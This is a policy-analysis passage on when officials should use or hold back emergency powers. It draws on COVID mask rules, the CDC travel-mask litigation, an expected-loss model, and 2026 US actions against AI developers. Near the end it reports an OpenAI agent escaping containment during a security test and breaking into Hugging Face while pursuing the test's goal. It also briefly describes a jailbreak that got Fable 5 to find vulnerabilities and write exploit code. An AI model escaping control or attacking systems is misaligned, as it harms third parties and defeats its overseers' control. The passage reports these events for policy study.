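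By the summer, officials could still impose mask rules, but few did, and those who tried met resistance or stopped quickly. A five-month break from the rules had not made masks easy to bring back. But this is a weak test of whether the break helped. A few hundred people a day were dying in July, far fewer than in February, so officials had less reason to insist. Americans might have been even less willing to wear masks if the rules had continued all spring. Resistance also varied by country, and Denmark, which lifted its restrictions in September 2021, brought some back that November.

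Walensky's plan depended on Americans later agreeing that things had worsened. By then, vaccines and earlier infections had made the disease less deadly for most people, and many no longer saw a rise in cases as a reason to act. An official who pauses a measure should expect to need stronger evidence to restart it than to continue it, because people will have got used to living without it.

### The appeal over the travel mask rule

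The CDC's only mask rule with legal force nationwide began in February 2021 and required masks on planes, trains and buses and in airports and stations. Two individuals and an advocacy group, the Health Freedom Defense Fund, challenged it in federal court in Florida. On 18 April 2022 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle struck it down nationwide, fifteen days before it was due to expire. The federal government stopped enforcing it that evening, and most large airlines dropped their own mask requirements.

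The CDC's authority came from a 1944 law on preventing the spread of disease between states. The law lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals or articles, followed by "other measures". The government argued that masks were a form of sanitation. Mizelle held that sanitation in this law meant cleaning something, and that masks don't do this. She also found that the agency had wrongly skipped the usual period for public comment and had not properly explained its decision.

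Her reading drew on the Supreme Court's ruling eight months earlier against the CDC's eviction ban, which was based on the same law. The Court had objected that evictions had only a remote connection with measures such as fumigation. The CDC's boldest use of the power thus gave its opponents an argument against a much more conventional use. Officials who use a statute in a marginal case may make it harder to use in the cases it was written for.

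On 20 April, the CDC asked the Justice Department to appeal. It said masks were still necessary on public transport and that it wanted the appeal to protect its public health authority. The government did not ask for a stay, which would have suspended the ruling during the appeal. Masks therefore remained optional, and the appeal was in practice about future epidemics.

The government had good reason to defend the CDC's power. If Mizelle's ruling stood, opponents of later CDC orders could cite it, and the agency's own lawyers might advise against useful steps. Her definition of sanitation could hinder the agency in an outbreak far deadlier than COVID-19. Leaving the ruling unchallenged would also have suggested that the government found it hard to rebut.

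But an appeal could have made matters worse. A trial judge's interpretation of a law does not bind other judges, and on 29 April another judge in the same Florida district upheld the mask rule in a separate case. A defeat in the appeals court would have bound every federal trial court in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and one in the Supreme Court would have bound courts nationwide. After the eviction ruling, the government had little reason to expect the Supreme Court to side with it. If the CDC had left Mizelle's decision alone, it could have argued the point again in a later emergency, perhaps before a more sympathetic judge and when the public was facing a more frightening disease.

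The courts never settled the question. The appeals court heard arguments in January 2023, but the federal COVID-19 emergency ended that May, leaving no prospect that the rule would return. In June the court declared the case moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide, and set aside Mizelle's ruling. Courts commonly do this when a case ends before the losing side can complete its appeal.

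The CDC had removed a bad precedent without risking a worse one, largely because the appeal took fourteen months, but it had won no ruling in its favour. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court's June 2022 climate decision strengthened the major questions doctrine, which opponents of a new mask rule would use. The agency can still argue that it has the power to require masks, but a court could reject that argument.

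### How an order to one company differs

None of these officials held back a legal power in a moderate crisis and then used it successfully in a graver one, so these cases provide little direct evidence on whether restraint protects a power from being curtailed. WHO delayed mainly to avoid offending governments, Whitty and Walensky were concerned with the public's cooperation, and the CDC went to court only after it had used its power for more than a year. The cases do give reason to doubt that officials gain credibility, or the public gains patience, while officials wait. WHO had less credibility after its delay over Ebola, and people were not obviously more willing to wear masks after a break from them.

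The fatigue argument has little relevance to an order against an AI developer. A mask rule depends on millions of people choosing every day to follow it, while an order to a developer needs only one company to obey, and a court can punish that company if it refuses. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's letter within hours. Customers may get angrier as an outage goes on, which could eventually lead lawmakers to pass a rider or a new law, but the order still works in the meantime.

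A WHO declaration achieves very little if governments stop believing WHO's alarms, whereas an order binds an AI developer even if the whole industry thinks the danger is imaginary. But the official who issues the order still needs judges and lawmakers to believe her, and a false alarm will make that harder the next time. An order could also alarm foreign governments into blocking the same model, or banks into dropping similar ones, just as dozens of countries barred West African travellers against WHO's advice. These reactions could do more damage than the order itself, and she has no power to stop them.

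A health rule usually applies to everyone in the same position, but an order to one company helps its competitors and can make people suspect officials of punishing an enemy or protecting a friend. Health officials lost support when people thought leaders were exempting themselves from the rules. An official who shuts down one developer's model will face a similar accusation if a rival's model with the same weakness stays available, so she needs to be able to justify the difference publicly.

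Lawsuits would also move faster. The challenge to the travel mask rule took about nine months to produce a ruling, because the rule only inconvenienced its opponents. A developer losing millions of dollars a day under an emergency order would ask a judge within days to suspend it. If the official lifts a short order once the danger has passed, the case may become moot before an appeals court can rule, as the mask case did. That could spare her a damaging precedent, but she can't rely on it. Judges are suspicious of officials who withdraw an order just to avoid losing, and they sometimes decide a moot case if the dispute is likely to recur and would always end too soon for an appeal.

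## Weighing the two risks with numbers

An official facing an early AI incident has to compare the harm she can prevent today with the harm that might follow later if she loses her emergency power. A short calculation puts the two on the same scale. Its numbers are all illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real emergency power over AI, but they show how the considerations fit together and which matter most.

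### The basic calculation

Divide the future into two periods. In the first, the official either issues an order or holds back. In the second, a graver crisis may come, and she or her successor may or may not still have the power to deal with it. The calculation needs five quantities:

- b is the net harm that acting now averts, after subtracting any harm the order does, such as cutting off a hospital from a model it relies on.
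- q is the chance of a graver crisis.
- H is the harm that crisis would do without the power.
- L is the part of that harm that the power would avert.
- p is the chance that the power is available in time, either because nobody removed it or because lawmakers restored it.

In a graver crisis, the power averts L if it is available and nothing if it isn't, so the average harm is H − pL. Multiplying this by the chance of such a crisis gives the expected later loss:

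expected later loss = q(H − pL)

Acting now can change both p and q. The official should act if b is greater than the amount by which acting raises the expected later loss.

Suppose H is 2,000 in arbitrary units, L is 1,000 and q is 0.30. The power has a 90 per cent chance of being available later if the official holds back, and an 80 per cent chance if she uses it.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected later loss |
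|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.30 × (2,000 − 0.9 × 1,000) | 330 |
| Act | 0.30 × (2,000 − 0.8 × 1,000) | 360 |
| Act, and make a graver crisis less likely | 0.27 × (2,000 − 0.8 × 1,000) | 324 |

The first two rows show that acting now adds 30 units of expected later harm, so she should act only if doing so averts more than 30 units now. When acting leaves q unchanged, as it does here, the added harm is q × L × the fall in p, which doesn't depend on H. An official therefore has little reason to save her power for even a terrible crisis if the power could do little about it.

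In the third row, acting also cuts the chance of a graver crisis from 30 to 27 per cent, perhaps because the order stops a criminal group before it learns to do something worse. The later loss is now lower than if she had held back, so acting is better even if it averts no harm today. The later loss is 330 either way when q is 0.275, so an order offsets the added risk to the power if it makes the graver crisis one-twelfth less likely.

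Acting can also make a worse crisis more likely. *Liquidity Risk Management* (Goodhart 2007) compares banks that hold too little cash to people who build homes on a flood plain. If the central bank always rescues them at once, banks have less reason to protect themselves. If AI developers relied on the government in the same way, and acting raised q to 0.33, the later loss would be 396 and the loss from acting would be 66. Such reliance seems less likely with a shutdown order than with a rescue loan, because the order costs the developer money and gives it a reason to be more careful.

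The calculation assumes that officials either keep a power or lose it entirely, but lawmakers often remove only part of it. In 2008 Congress barred the Treasury from using its Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds. According to Brookings' *What is the Exchange Stabilization Fund?* (2020, since updated), the Treasury still used the fund to support Federal Reserve lending during COVID-19 and proposed to use it for Argentina in October 2025. If lawmakers would probably remove only part of a power, the official should count only the harm that part would have averted, which lowers the estimated risk of using the power now.

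### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were in the first example, where acting increased the expected later loss by 30. A negative result means that acting reduces the expected later loss.

| Input | Lower value | Price of acting | Higher value | Price of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a graver crisis, whatever she does | 0.20 | 20 | 0.40 | 40 |
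| Harm the power would avert in that crisis | 500 | 15 | 1,500 | 45 |
| Chance that the power is available after use | 0.70 | 60 | 0.85 | 15 |
| Chance of a graver crisis if she acts (0.30 if not) | 0.27 | −6 | 0.33 | 66 |

The answer depends most on whether acting changes the chance of a graver crisis. Acting reduces expected harm by 12 units for each percentage point it takes off that chance, but adds only 3 units for each percentage point it takes off the chance of keeping the power. The first effect is larger because preventing a crisis avoids all of its harm, while keeping the power avoids only the part that an order could avert. The case for cutting interest rates early when they are already near zero rests on the same point.

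The result is different if the power could deal with the whole of the later crisis. Suppose H and L are both 1,000. Lowering the chance of the crisis by one percentage point then gains 2 units, while lowering the chance of keeping the power by one point loses 3. Acting would have to halve the chance of a graver crisis, to 15 per cent, to be justified on this ground alone. The case for saving a power is therefore strongest when the power is close to a complete remedy. A shutdown order might be a complete remedy while a model runs only on its developer's servers, but not after the weights have leaked.

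An official has little to go on when she chooses these inputs. People who know the technology well offer probabilities. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said last year that there is a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". But she can't use his figure as q, because it doesn't refer to a fixed period or account for whether her power would help if things went badly.

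She can still check whether her guesses change the decision. If acting now would avert 100 units of harm, she should act in all eight cases in the table. If it would avert only 10, she should act in just the one case where acting makes the graver crisis less likely. Between those amounts, the decision depends on numbers that reasonable people will dispute. She should spend her time there working out whether the present incident could lead to a worse one, since that affects the answer most.

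The calculation also treats a 30 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units as no worse than a certain loss of 300. Someone who thinks an irreversible disaster deserves extra weight can raise H and L. Raising them makes losing the power worse, but it also makes preventing the crisis more important, so it does not by itself favour holding back.

### Repeated incidents

An official may face many moderate incidents before a severe one. If each use of the power carries a 5 per cent risk of losing it, the chance of still having it after five uses is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent. The Treasury's 40 uses of its fund before 1995 suggest a range of risk for an ordinary use that includes 5 per cent. The estimate should be higher for an order as unusual as the Mexican loans.

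In the first example, keeping the power averts q × L, or 300 units, of expected later harm, so a 5 per cent risk of losing it adds 15 units of expected harm per use. If she can avert 10 units in each of the five incidents, always acting averts about 45 units, allowing for the chance that she loses the power along the way, but adds about 68 units of expected later harm. If she can avert 20 units in each, always acting averts about 90, which is more than the harm it adds. In this example, using the power is justified only in incidents where it would avert more than 15 units.

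The political scientist Robert Axelrod worked out a general version of this problem for military secrets such as double agents and broken codes. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted it to secret ways of breaking into an enemy's computers. Using one may reveal it, but the enemy may also happen to fix the weakness while the attacker waits. Emergency powers have the same structure, because officials can lose them through use and can also lose them while they sit idle. Axelrod and Iliev give the long-run value of the resource, V, as:

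V = u(G + wSV) + (1 − u)wPV

Here u is the chance that this year's event is serious enough for the owner to use the resource, and G is the average gain when that happens. S is the chance that the resource survives the year if used, and P is the chance that it survives if unused. The weight on next year's gains compared with this year's, w, is 0.9. The owner should therefore use the resource whenever today's gain exceeds w(P − S)V, the expected value lost by using it.

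They illustrated this with the roll of a die, where the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. They also described a version in which severe events are much worse than ordinary ones, with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the best rule in each version for a resource with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year it goes unused. The middle column comes from their results, and the last from applying their formula to the doubling stakes.

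| Chance of surviving a use | Best rule, stakes 1 to 6 | Best rule, stakes 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Use at any stakes | Use at 4 or more |
| 40% | Use at 3 or more | Use at 8 or more |
| 10% | Use at 3 or more | Use at 16 or more |

When use adds only a little to the risk of loss, the owner should use the resource often. Even if use nearly always destroys the resource, an owner facing stakes of 1 to 6 should use it in four years out of six, because it may soon disappear anyway. Waiting for a rare event makes sense only if that event is far worse than the usual ones. AI incidents may well follow the doubling pattern, which supports a higher threshold for using emergency powers than an official would choose if she expected future incidents to resemble past ones.

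The risk of losing an unused power usually depends on time, because the power may have a fixed expiry date or other officials might misuse it. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) notes in a footnote that if the yearly risk is constant, the risk between events is larger when events are rare. An official who expects the next AI incident within months therefore loses little by waiting, but if incidents come years apart, the power may be gone before the next one.

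A power that is about to expire is the extreme case. Mathematicians have studied how an aircraft with limited ammunition should fire at enemies that arrive at random, when it needs to survive only until a set time. *The Spend-It-All Region and Small Time Results for the Continuous Bomber Problem* (2010) proves that if little enough time or ammunition is left, the best policy is to fire everything at the next enemy. An official whose power will lapse next week seems to be in the same position, except that a controversial order just before a renewal vote could affect whether lawmakers renew the power, while a pilot's shots do not affect whether he gets more ammunition.

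Two assumptions limit how well this model applies to AI. It takes the stakes as given, so using the resource never makes a later crisis less likely, although that was the most important effect in the two-period example. It also assumes that the current situation doesn't affect what happens next. Axelrod showed that a fixed threshold is the best rule in this model, but not always in a broader class of models where the current situation does have an effect. If AI incidents tend to escalate, an official may be right to act on a small incident that is growing but not on a larger one that is nearly over.

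The chance that a power survives use is also hard to estimate, even afterwards. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China stopped exporting rare earths, materials that makers of electronics and cars need. Japan released him within three days of the halt. Axelrod and Iliev wrote in 2014 that China should have saved this leverage for a more important dispute, because Japan, the United States and others responded by investing in their own supplies, and China could not use it in the same way again. But China restricted rare earth exports again in 2025, and car makers in several countries soon ran short of magnets. China had either lost less leverage than they thought or regained it.

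### How timing changes the price

The two-period calculation assumes that lawmakers or judges have already removed the power when the graver crisis arrives. If the crisis comes sooner, officials can still use the power. Congress took nearly ten months to limit the Treasury's fund after the Mexican loans, and an AI power might also take ten months to remove. If the possible dates for a graver crisis were spread evenly over the next 20 months, half would fall before the power was removed, and the expected loss from acting in the first example would drop from 30 to 15. If they were spread evenly over the next five years, only a sixth would fall before removal, and the expected loss would be 25.

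An official who expects AI to become much more dangerous within a year therefore has less reason to save her power than one who expects the danger to build up slowly. If a crisis came next month, she would still have the power whether or not she had already used it. This may seem backwards, since a crisis that is close feels like a stronger reason to keep the power ready.

The advantage shrinks if lawmakers curtail the power quickly. Congress took two weeks to ban further guarantees like the one the Treasury gave money market funds in September 2008. The Treasury had not sought specific authority from Congress for that guarantee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury’s Exchange Stabilization Fund and COVID-19* (2020). The New Bagehot Project's *Account Guarantee Programs* puts withdrawals from the funds at $439 billion in three weeks.

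The existing guarantee continued for a year, covered more than $3 trillion, collected $1.2 billion in fees and paid no claims. Using the power was probably worth losing it, because the crisis was severe, the harm it could avert was very large, and the next comparable run on these funds did not come until 2020. The case shows that an official can't assume she will have ten months, particularly if Congress is already writing a law to which it can attach a ban. A court could act just as quickly against an AI order.

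Using an emergency power now does more expected future harm if Congress is slow to restore powers it has curtailed. In the first example, suppose that use raises the chance of curtailment by ten percentage points. If Congress would never restore the power in time, the expected future harm from using it is 30. If Congress would restore it in time in half of all cases, use lowers the chance that the power is available by only five points, and the expected harm falls to 15.

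Congress has been slow to create new AI powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI systems to slow down or shut down. A Democrat and a Republican introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into another company's systems. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), although its Democratic sponsor wants to pass it before this Congress ends. If it passes, the department would have 90 days to write the rules.

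Other proposals face similar delays. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found three AI bills in the Senate and no timetable for a vote on any of them. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects bipartisan interest to create openings next year but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Congress is considering these new powers in ordinary times, and it would move faster during a visible catastrophe. But if an incident is over within hours, Congress has almost no chance of re-granting powers in time, however frightened lawmakers are.

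### When the official cannot tell how serious the incident is

The example so far assumes the official knows that the present incident is moderate. In practice, it may be the first hours of the graver crisis. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of this, and that an immediate order would then avert 1,000 units of harm. This possibility alone adds 50 units to the expected benefit of acting, which is more than the loss of 30, and any chance above 3 per cent would also outweigh that loss.

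A short delay may do much less harm than holding back altogether. If she could watch for a day and still avert 800 of the 1,000 units, waiting would add 10 units of harm on average (5 per cent of 200). It might also let her avoid an unnecessary order. She would have good reason to wait a day for better evidence about a slow fraud campaign. If thieves were copying a model's weights, a day's delay could leave her unable to avert nearly all of the 1,000 units, so she should act on the evidence she has.

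Acting on weak evidence produces false alarms, which can make people less willing to believe the next warning. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, studied this effect for severe weather. In the standard calculation, a forecaster should warn when the chance of a storm exceeds the cost of precautions divided by the loss they prevent. In their version of the fable, villagers lose $60 of work each time they run to the flock, and a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, although as many as nine in ten of his warnings could then be false.

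They then assumed that people respond less often when warnings are less reliable. In their simplest version, where precautions cost very little compared with the possible loss, the best threshold rises from close to zero to about 58 per cent. But when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced total costs by less than 5 per cent, because warnings that met it came too seldom to help much. Roulston and Smith also say the relation between false alarms and people's response is poorly understood.

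If an official issues an order to one AI developer, the effect on later crises would come through the judges and lawmakers who can take the power away. That gives the official some reason to want stronger evidence than the order's immediate effects alone would require. But strong evidence may well be rare in the early hours of AI incidents, and if it is, an official who insists on it will fail to act in most of the incidents where an early order could have helped.

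### How saving a power can turn into never using it

Goodhart tells a fable about a traveller who reaches a railway station late at night and finds one taxi waiting. The driver refuses to take him because a local law requires one taxi to stand ready at the station at all times. Goodhart was criticising rules that make banks hold a minimum amount of cash, which they then cannot spend when they need it. Similarly, an official who always saves her emergency powers for a worse crisis never uses them.

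Reserves can go unused even when the rules allow people to draw on them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, European authorities urged banks to keep lending by drawing on some of the capital they hold against losses. The largest banks were allowed to cut their main capital ratio by more than a third. According to *Pandemic exposes design flaws in bank capital buffers*, the average ratio at 147 European banks had fallen by only 0.2 percentage points by mid-2020, to 14.7 per cent. Government support for borrowers kept losses down, so banks needed the reserve less than regulators had feared. But each bank also had to worry that investors would see a lower ratio as a sign of weakness.

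A threshold can keep rising in the same way, so that no incident ever meets it. Each incident an official lets pass may convince her that AI is becoming more dangerous. She then expects a worse crisis, values the power she is saving more, and raises the threshold for using it. If the threshold rises as fast as the incidents get worse, she never acts, even though each decision looks reasonable at the time.

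Meanwhile, she may lose the power for other reasons. If the resource in the die example has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each idle year, an owner who waits for a six has only an even chance of using it before it disappears. If she waits for an event with a 5 per cent chance each year, her chance of ever using it falls to about 21 per cent.

An official who wants to avoid a fight can also use "save it for later" as an excuse, because nobody can prove that a worse crisis isn't coming. A colleague can test her reasoning by asking which incidents of the past few years would have been serious enough to justify using the power. If she can't name one, or describe a plausible future incident in which she would act, she probably isn't saving the power for anything.

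An official who holds back can even lose the power if people see the harm and blame her for it, as nearly happened to the World Health Organization after Ebola. Goodhart notes that when a central bank lets banks fail, many people will insist that an earlier rescue would have worked, and nobody can disprove it. In the first example, the official had a 90 per cent chance of keeping her power if she held back. Suppose there is an even chance that people will blame her for holding back, and that blame would cut her chance of keeping the power to 70 per cent. Her overall chance is then 80 per cent, the same as if she had used it. Using the power therefore doesn't lower her chance of keeping it, and she should use it whenever the order would do more good than harm today.

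## The emergency actions taken over AI in 2026

American officials used exceptional legal powers against an AI developer twice in 2026, both times against Anthropic. They also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and the White House said it was monitoring the situation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announces that it will treat the company as a supply-chain risk |
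| 3 March | Hegseth makes the designation formal |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shuts both off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the order |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Members of both parties introduce a bill for federal shutdown orders |
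| 27 August | A California court rules against the Pentagon's designation under one statute |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the designation under another |

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the terms of a contract rather than an AI incident. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

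According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on 24 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

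Hegseth relied on a procurement law known as Section 3252 and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under the 2018 Act, he declared that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He was therefore using an emergency authority, even though no AI system had caused any harm. His department then allowed 180 days for removing Anthropic's products. Anthropic told the court that the department was demanding up to six more months of access to Claude while forbidding defense contractors to use it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

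Anthropic sued on 9 March, six days after the formal designation, challenging the use of each statute in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation within weeks and ruled against it permanently on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misread the statute. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, produced after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. By the time Lin ruled, the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

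Lin also refused to delay her final order by even seven days. She wrote that the officials had obeyed her temporary order for more than five months without identifying any harm from it. Officials will find it hard to keep claiming that a measure is urgent after months without it.

The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, declined in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, because it thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that building restrictions into a model through training counts as manipulation,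 whatever the motive.

That ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the department "virtually unchecked power" over its contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

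Officials used two powers against Anthropic over the same dispute, and the courts narrowed one and widened the other. The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference, but the judges also disagreed about the evidence. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery. Lin thought this left the government with almost no case. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

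For now the government probably has more authority than it had in February. Lin's reading of section 3252 does not bind other judges, while the appeals court's reading of the 2018 Act carries much more weight. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling could let officials use the Act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. So when officials use a power controversially, a court can end up strengthening it, at least when the statute is broad. But this dispute was about military purchasing, where judges usually defer to officials, and they may defer less to an official who cuts off public access.

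### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on computer defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

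The Commerce Department's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. Rozenshtein noted that barring foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

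#### The two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI whom Rozenshtein quotes, gave the fullest version of the government's account. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he thought serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

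Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It did not think this justified recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Neither this statement nor the later one mentions the request that Sacks described.

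Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf and had a great deal of money at stake, but officials had the report and could check the tests. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

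Officials may have had another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. If the report is right, the order makes more sense, because barring foreigners is an obvious response to foreign copying but a strange one to a jailbreak that an American criminal could use just as well.

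#### Whether the law allowed it

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies. Lawyers had expected Commerce to rely on its authority over activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Although the regulation concerns only certain countries, the order covered people of every foreign nationality. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

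The larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Under the regulations, the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. According to the Harvard essay, answering a prompt may not release anything, since the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In 2016 Commerce explained that the mere possibility of access to a technology was not a release.

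Commerce could reply that access lets foreigners copy a model through *distillation*, asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this. But according to the essay, the same rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If handing over a program is not a release despite that possibility, access to a model may not be one either.

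Rozenshtein suggests a theory more favourable to the government. A model's answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build something the regulations cover, such as equipment for cyberattacks. However, the letter required a licence for the two models and did not mention particular answers, so a court that accepted this theory could still have found the order too broad.

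#### How it ended

On 14 June, security experts published an open letter asking the government to reconsider. AI Village, a group that has run public exercises in breaking AI safeguards, helped draft it. The group's *On Fable and Export Controls* accepted that governments may regulate AI but argued that no current model can resist every jailbreak, so officials could not consistently require models to do so. It also said that programmers, many of them not American, rely on these models to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. If the group was right that the order did more harm than good, officials had no reason to issue it, even if using the power carried no risk of losing it.

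A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, eleven days after the order. Meanwhile, Anthropic was negotiating, and it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order entirely. Public access resumed the next day.

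In return, Anthropic promised to search for security weaknesses and deal with them, to work on standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Congress has never required developers to get federal approval before offering a model to the public, but the letter had much the same effect for 18 days.

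### The request to OpenAI

Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities, according to Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, which suggests it was willing to accept it temporarily.

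A request puts an emergency power at much less risk than an order does. It does not depend on a reading of the Export Control Reform Act, so a court has little to strike down, and a company that agrees has no obvious grounds to sue. An official who worries about losing a power should usually try asking first. But OpenAI received its request in the same month that Commerce shut off a competitor's models, and it may have agreed partly because it thought it could receive a similar letter. If so, the request worked partly because officials had shown that they would use the power, and a developer that expects them never to use it has less reason to cooperate.

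Requests are also not subject to the checks that make orders legitimate. Officials do not have to state a legal basis or publish evidence, and companies left off the approved list may not learn why. If officials get most of what they want through requests, lawmakers could come to see the practice as licensing without a law. The complaint that the President went around Congress did a lot of damage after the loans to Mexico.

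### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI said that one of its agents had escaped from a security test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts openly available AI models and data. The agent was pursuing the test's goal, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). Unlike the June jailbreak, this was an attack on a real company.

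The national cyber director's office, the federal cyber defence agency and the National Security Agency did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Revell (2026) reports in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident on 23 July. Neither account describes an order to OpenAI or the use of any emergency authority, and neither quotes an official who said they were holding a power back for later.

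There were other good reasons not to issue an order that week. Hugging Face had already contained the attack, and OpenAI had admitted responsibility and said it was strengthening its safeguards. Choper's rule is to leave a power unused when somebody else can deal with the harm, so it would also have supported issuing no order. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a technical report that blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security, and had taken steps to stop its agents mounting such attacks (Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*). The available powers also fitted the case badly, because an attack by an American developer's system on an American company is not an export, and the President would have struggled to find the foreign threat that IEEPA requires.

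The June order may have made officials more cautious. They had lifted it only three weeks earlier, after a public argument about whether the danger was real, and the Treasury seems to have become similarly hesitant after Mexico. But the timing is the only evidence that the order had this effect, and the other explanations are sufficient on their own.

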